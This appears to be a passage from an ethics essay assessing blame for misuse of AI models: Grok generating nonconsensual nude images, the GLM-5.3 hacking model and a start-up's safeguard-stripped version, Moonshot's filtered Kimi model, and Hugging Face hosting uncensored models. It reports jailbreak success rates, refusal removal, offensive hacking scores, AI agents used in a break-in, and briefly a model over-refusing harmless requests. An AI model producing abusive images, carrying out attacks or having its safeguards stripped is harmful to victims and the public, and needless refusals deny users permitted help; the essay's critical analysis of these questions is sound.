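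xAI came closer to doing harm than any publisher of an open-weight model does, because its own system made and posted these pictures, whereas a downloadable model is a tool that somebody else runs. The system could have refused each request, but xAI, like Quinn's passenger on the train, let a machine under its control keep running.

xAI also had plenty of warning. In August 2025 The Verge reported that a "spicy" setting in the company's video generator had produced nude videos of the singer Taylor Swift. xAI's own rules already banned pornographic depictions of real people, so it had anticipated the danger but had not built a reliable safeguard against it.

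The users who asked for the pictures are fully to blame for asking, but this doesn't excuse xAI, because refusals exist to stop such requests. Other programs for making fake nudes were available, but Grok gave millions of people the ability to make them and published the results where the victims' friends could see them. Allowing these requests had almost no benefit to weigh against the harm, since a program can refuse to undress strangers and still edit ordinary photographs well. The restrictions of 14 January suggest that xAI could have tried to block such requests earlier, and charging for the feature in the meantime was a poor substitute. xAI also couldn't blame a separate host, since it had bought X the year before.

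xAI was seriously at fault, but how seriously depends partly on what its leaders knew. Musk said in mid-January that he was not aware of any naked images of minors made by Grok. His statement did not cover adults or children in bikinis. CNN, citing an unnamed source, reported that he had pushed back against guardrails for Grok. If that is right, xAI was reckless from the start. If its staff merely failed to anticipate how people would use the new feature, they were negligent at first and reckless once the complaints arrived.

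### GLM-5.3 and the company that stripped it

The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. It released them on 28 August. Three days later Abliteration, a start-up whose slogan is that its AI "doesn't say no", launched a version without many of the safeguards, so its responsibility needs to be judged separately from Z.ai's.

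Z.ai can't claim it was unaware of its model's hacking abilities. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the company wrote in its own documentation that these abilities had grown faster than expected. On one test of exploiting flaws, the score rose from 24.4 for GLM-5.2 to 54.4 for GLM-5.3.

The company did take precautions. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that it screens risky requests, monitors the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. But only the training is included in the released weights, and it seems to have been weak. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. But their concern about the model's abilities has some independent support, because a US government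 testing centre had already rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

Z.ai's best reason for the release was that small security teams and free-software developers should have advanced defensive tools, which a few closed-model companies would otherwise control. This reason is serious, and Fasano and colleagues accept that the model can help defenders. But Z.ai could have pursued it more safely by giving small teams early access and publishing the weights later. Anthropic first gave its own hacking-capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Two weeks was a short delay for a model whose abilities had surprised its makers. Z.ai probably published too early, and since it knew about the danger, that would make it reckless, though less so than a developer that took no precautions.

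Abliteration says its service is for respectable customers. Its page *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway* mentions companies that test security, teams that moderate online content, researchers, and defence and government users. There is demand for such a service. Gizmodo notes that many customers complained when Anthropic's Fable 5 refused harmless requests about biology and cybersecurity.

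Abliteration, the start-up, may contribute to any harm more by running GLM-5.3 for its customers than by removing the model's refusals. If simple tricks usually defeat the model's safeguards, a skilled attacker gains little when someone removes them. But running the model is difficult. KIberblick gives a minimum of 217 gigabytes and calls the hardware hurdle brutal. Abliteration's customers need neither the hardware nor the skill to strip the safeguards themselves.

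Unlike an open-weight publisher, Abliteration could therefore also vet and monitor its customers. The safeguards it advertises instead let customers set their own rules for the model and keep records of how their staff use it, while Abliteration itself keeps no data by default. This helps an honest bank supervise its employees, but it doesn't protect the public from a dishonest customer, who can write permissive rules for himself.

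Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, called it "alarming" that American companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. He was addressing policymakers, but a lack of regulation doesn't settle whether the companies behaved well. He is right that the capabilities are dangerous. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on known browser flaws in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). In a separate set of tests, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request once its restrictions were removed.

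If Abliteration vets its customers carefully, it deserves little blame, because it is doing much the same thing as OpenAI does for defenders. If it sells the model to anyone with a credit card, it is more clearly reckless than Z.ai, because it could monitor its customers and has chosen not to. A company that publishes a model with weak refusals should expect someone to remove them, though perhaps not within three days, so Abliteration's involvement doesn't reduce Z.ai's blame.

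Victims can still have a complaint against whoever modified a model, even if its developer permitted the change, so the licence matters less than it might seem. KIberblick says GLM-5.3 does not come under the MIT licence, a common one that permits nearly everything. If the actual terms forbid what Abliteration did, it has wronged Z.ai too. If they allow it, Z.ai had even more reason to foresee such a service.

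People also dispute whether anyone has been harmed. Blanco cites Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, as finding no serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after the weights appeared. This counts against the most alarming predictions, but victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. When Hugging Face first described the break-in of July 2026, it did not know whether the attacking agents, which turned out to be OpenAI's, ran on an unrestricted open-weight model or on a closed one whose safeguards had been bypassed. The lack of public cases is therefore only modest evidence that attacks are rare. It can lower our estimate of the risk, but it can't show that the risk was acceptable when Z.ai and Abliteration decided to take it.

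### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot sacrificed more as a precaution when it cut hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. That doubled the share of tasks the model failed and gave up about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, which had scored 33 percent.

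It published the weights on 4 November. By 11 November, according to Stokel-Walker, an uploader on Hugging Face was advertising an "unrestricted" version.

Removing a model's refusals does not restore knowledge that its developer filtered out, so the uploader may not have undone Moonshot's precaution. Retraining can restore such knowledge with few resources, at least in the much smaller biology models that researchers have tested, but we cannot tell from the word "unrestricted" whether the uploader retrained the model.

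If the modifier removed only the refusals, Moonshot's main precaution still works, and he is to blame for making the model's remaining abilities easier to misuse. If he also restored the missing skill, he added more to the danger and has a weaker excuse, because he can't say he only wanted a model that answers questions.

Moonshot deserves credit in either case. It made its product worse at something customers value to protect strangers, and it chose a safeguard that survives the removal of refusals. But it still had to justify publishing a model that completed 81 percent of the tasks, because reducing a danger doesn't remove responsibility for the danger that remains. If the benefits to defenders and small firms were large enough, Moonshot did nothing wrong. If they were not, it was wrong to publish, but it deserves less blame than Z.ai because it gave up more to reduce the risk.

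### Hugging Face as a host

Hugging Face enables harm by distributing these models, though it did not train them or remove their safeguards. It can stop supplying new copies at any time, so keeping a model available is partly a new decision each day.

Its content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October 2026, the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 labelled for "offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker found that another stripped version by the same uploader stayed up, as did the model whose makers said it had produced ransomware. The company did not answer his questions about why it had removed one and kept the others.

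Hugging Face has a reasonable argument for tolerating some models with their safeguards removed. Its policy bans only models designed for crime, and a model that doesn't refuse requests is not necessarily designed for that. In July the site held more than 6,500 models labelled as having no safeguards left, and nobody could study the purpose of each one closely. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that professionals can use such models to investigate weaknesses, according to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*.

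This argument doesn't cover the model advertised for ransomware. Its makers have stated what it can do, a journalist has pointed it out, and checking one page takes a few minutes. A security tester might still want the model, but Hugging Face could at least ask its makers for an explanation and check who downloads it. If the site acts only when a model's name sounds criminal, publishers will learn to use less suggestive names.

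Woodward points out that determined criminals can remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that this is very different from making such a model available to everybody. A host that takes these models down would mostly stop less skilled and less determined people. Few of them may be able to run a model as demanding as GLM-5.3, which would make removing it less valuable than removing a small model that works on a laptop.

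何 also quotes two researchers who disagree about the wider policy. Catherine Flick, who studies the ethics of technology, thinks the benefits of models stripped of safeguards don't outweigh their risks, partly because nobody can control them after release. Andrew Arditi would prefer something between a model its developer fully controls and one with almost no restrictions. A host could encourage this compromise by accepting models that refuse less while setting stricter requirements for people who upload or download models that refuse nothing.

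Hugging Face is at fault for the models it knows are advertised for malicious uses, and only slightly at fault for the thousands it has had no reason to examine. Its fault grows with each specific warning it ignores. Its removal of one model shows that it can act when it wants to. The removal does not show that it was wrong to keep the rest, since it may have had a good reason to treat them differently, but it has not publicly given one.

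### What the three accounts imply

The judgments so far rest on duties, knowledge and reasons. Kaiserman's, Bazargan-Forward's and Floridi's accounts would each add something different, though none of them is about these releases.

| Case | Kaiserman: contribution | Bazargan-Forward: authorisation | Floridi: responsibility by default | Fact that could change the verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
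| Mistral 7B | Probably small, because similar models were available | Mistral authorised no one's misuse | Mistral and the users | How many people misused it who would not have used Llama 2 |
| Grok | Very large, because xAI's system made the images | Users authorised the edits they requested; xAI is directly answerable | xAI and the users | When xAI's leaders knew, and whether they resisted safeguards |
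| GLM-5.3 | Large for Abliteration if its customers could not run the model; uncertain for Z.ai | Z.ai did not authorise attacks, and nor did Abliteration unless it agreed to them | Z.ai, Abliteration and the attackers | How carefully Abliteration checks its customers |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Smaller for Moonshot if the filtering still limits attackers | Moonshot did not authorise the stripping | Moonshot, the uploader and the attackers | Whether anyone restored the missing skill |
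| Hugging Face | Larger for models that are hard to find elsewhere | Uploaders authorised it to distribute their files; it did not authorise attacks | The host, along with everyone above it | Why it removed one model and kept others |

Bazargan-Forward's column gives no developer or host any extra responsibility for what users did. Authorisation does help explain why someone who asks Grok for a picture can't excuse himself by saying that the machine made it, since the machine was carrying out his request. xAI is directly answerable for what its own system did, so it can't excuse itself by saying that it was only following his instructions.

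Floridi's column has the opposite problem, because it lists nearly everyone. This is useful if we want the developer, the modifier and the host to cooperate, but we can't use it to explain why xAI, which let its system keep producing the pictures, behaved worse than Moonshot, which weakened its product to make it safer.

Kaiserman's account can distinguish them, but it needs probabilities nobody has measured. We don't know how likely an attacker was to find another model as good as GLM-5.3 in September 2026, or how many of Abliteration's customers could have run it themselves. We can still compare companies roughly. A company that gives unskilled people an ability they could not have gained otherwise contributes more than one that gives experts a slightly more convenient copy. A judge can then ask what each company knew and whether it had a good enough reason, without first deciding what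 percentage of the blame is left.
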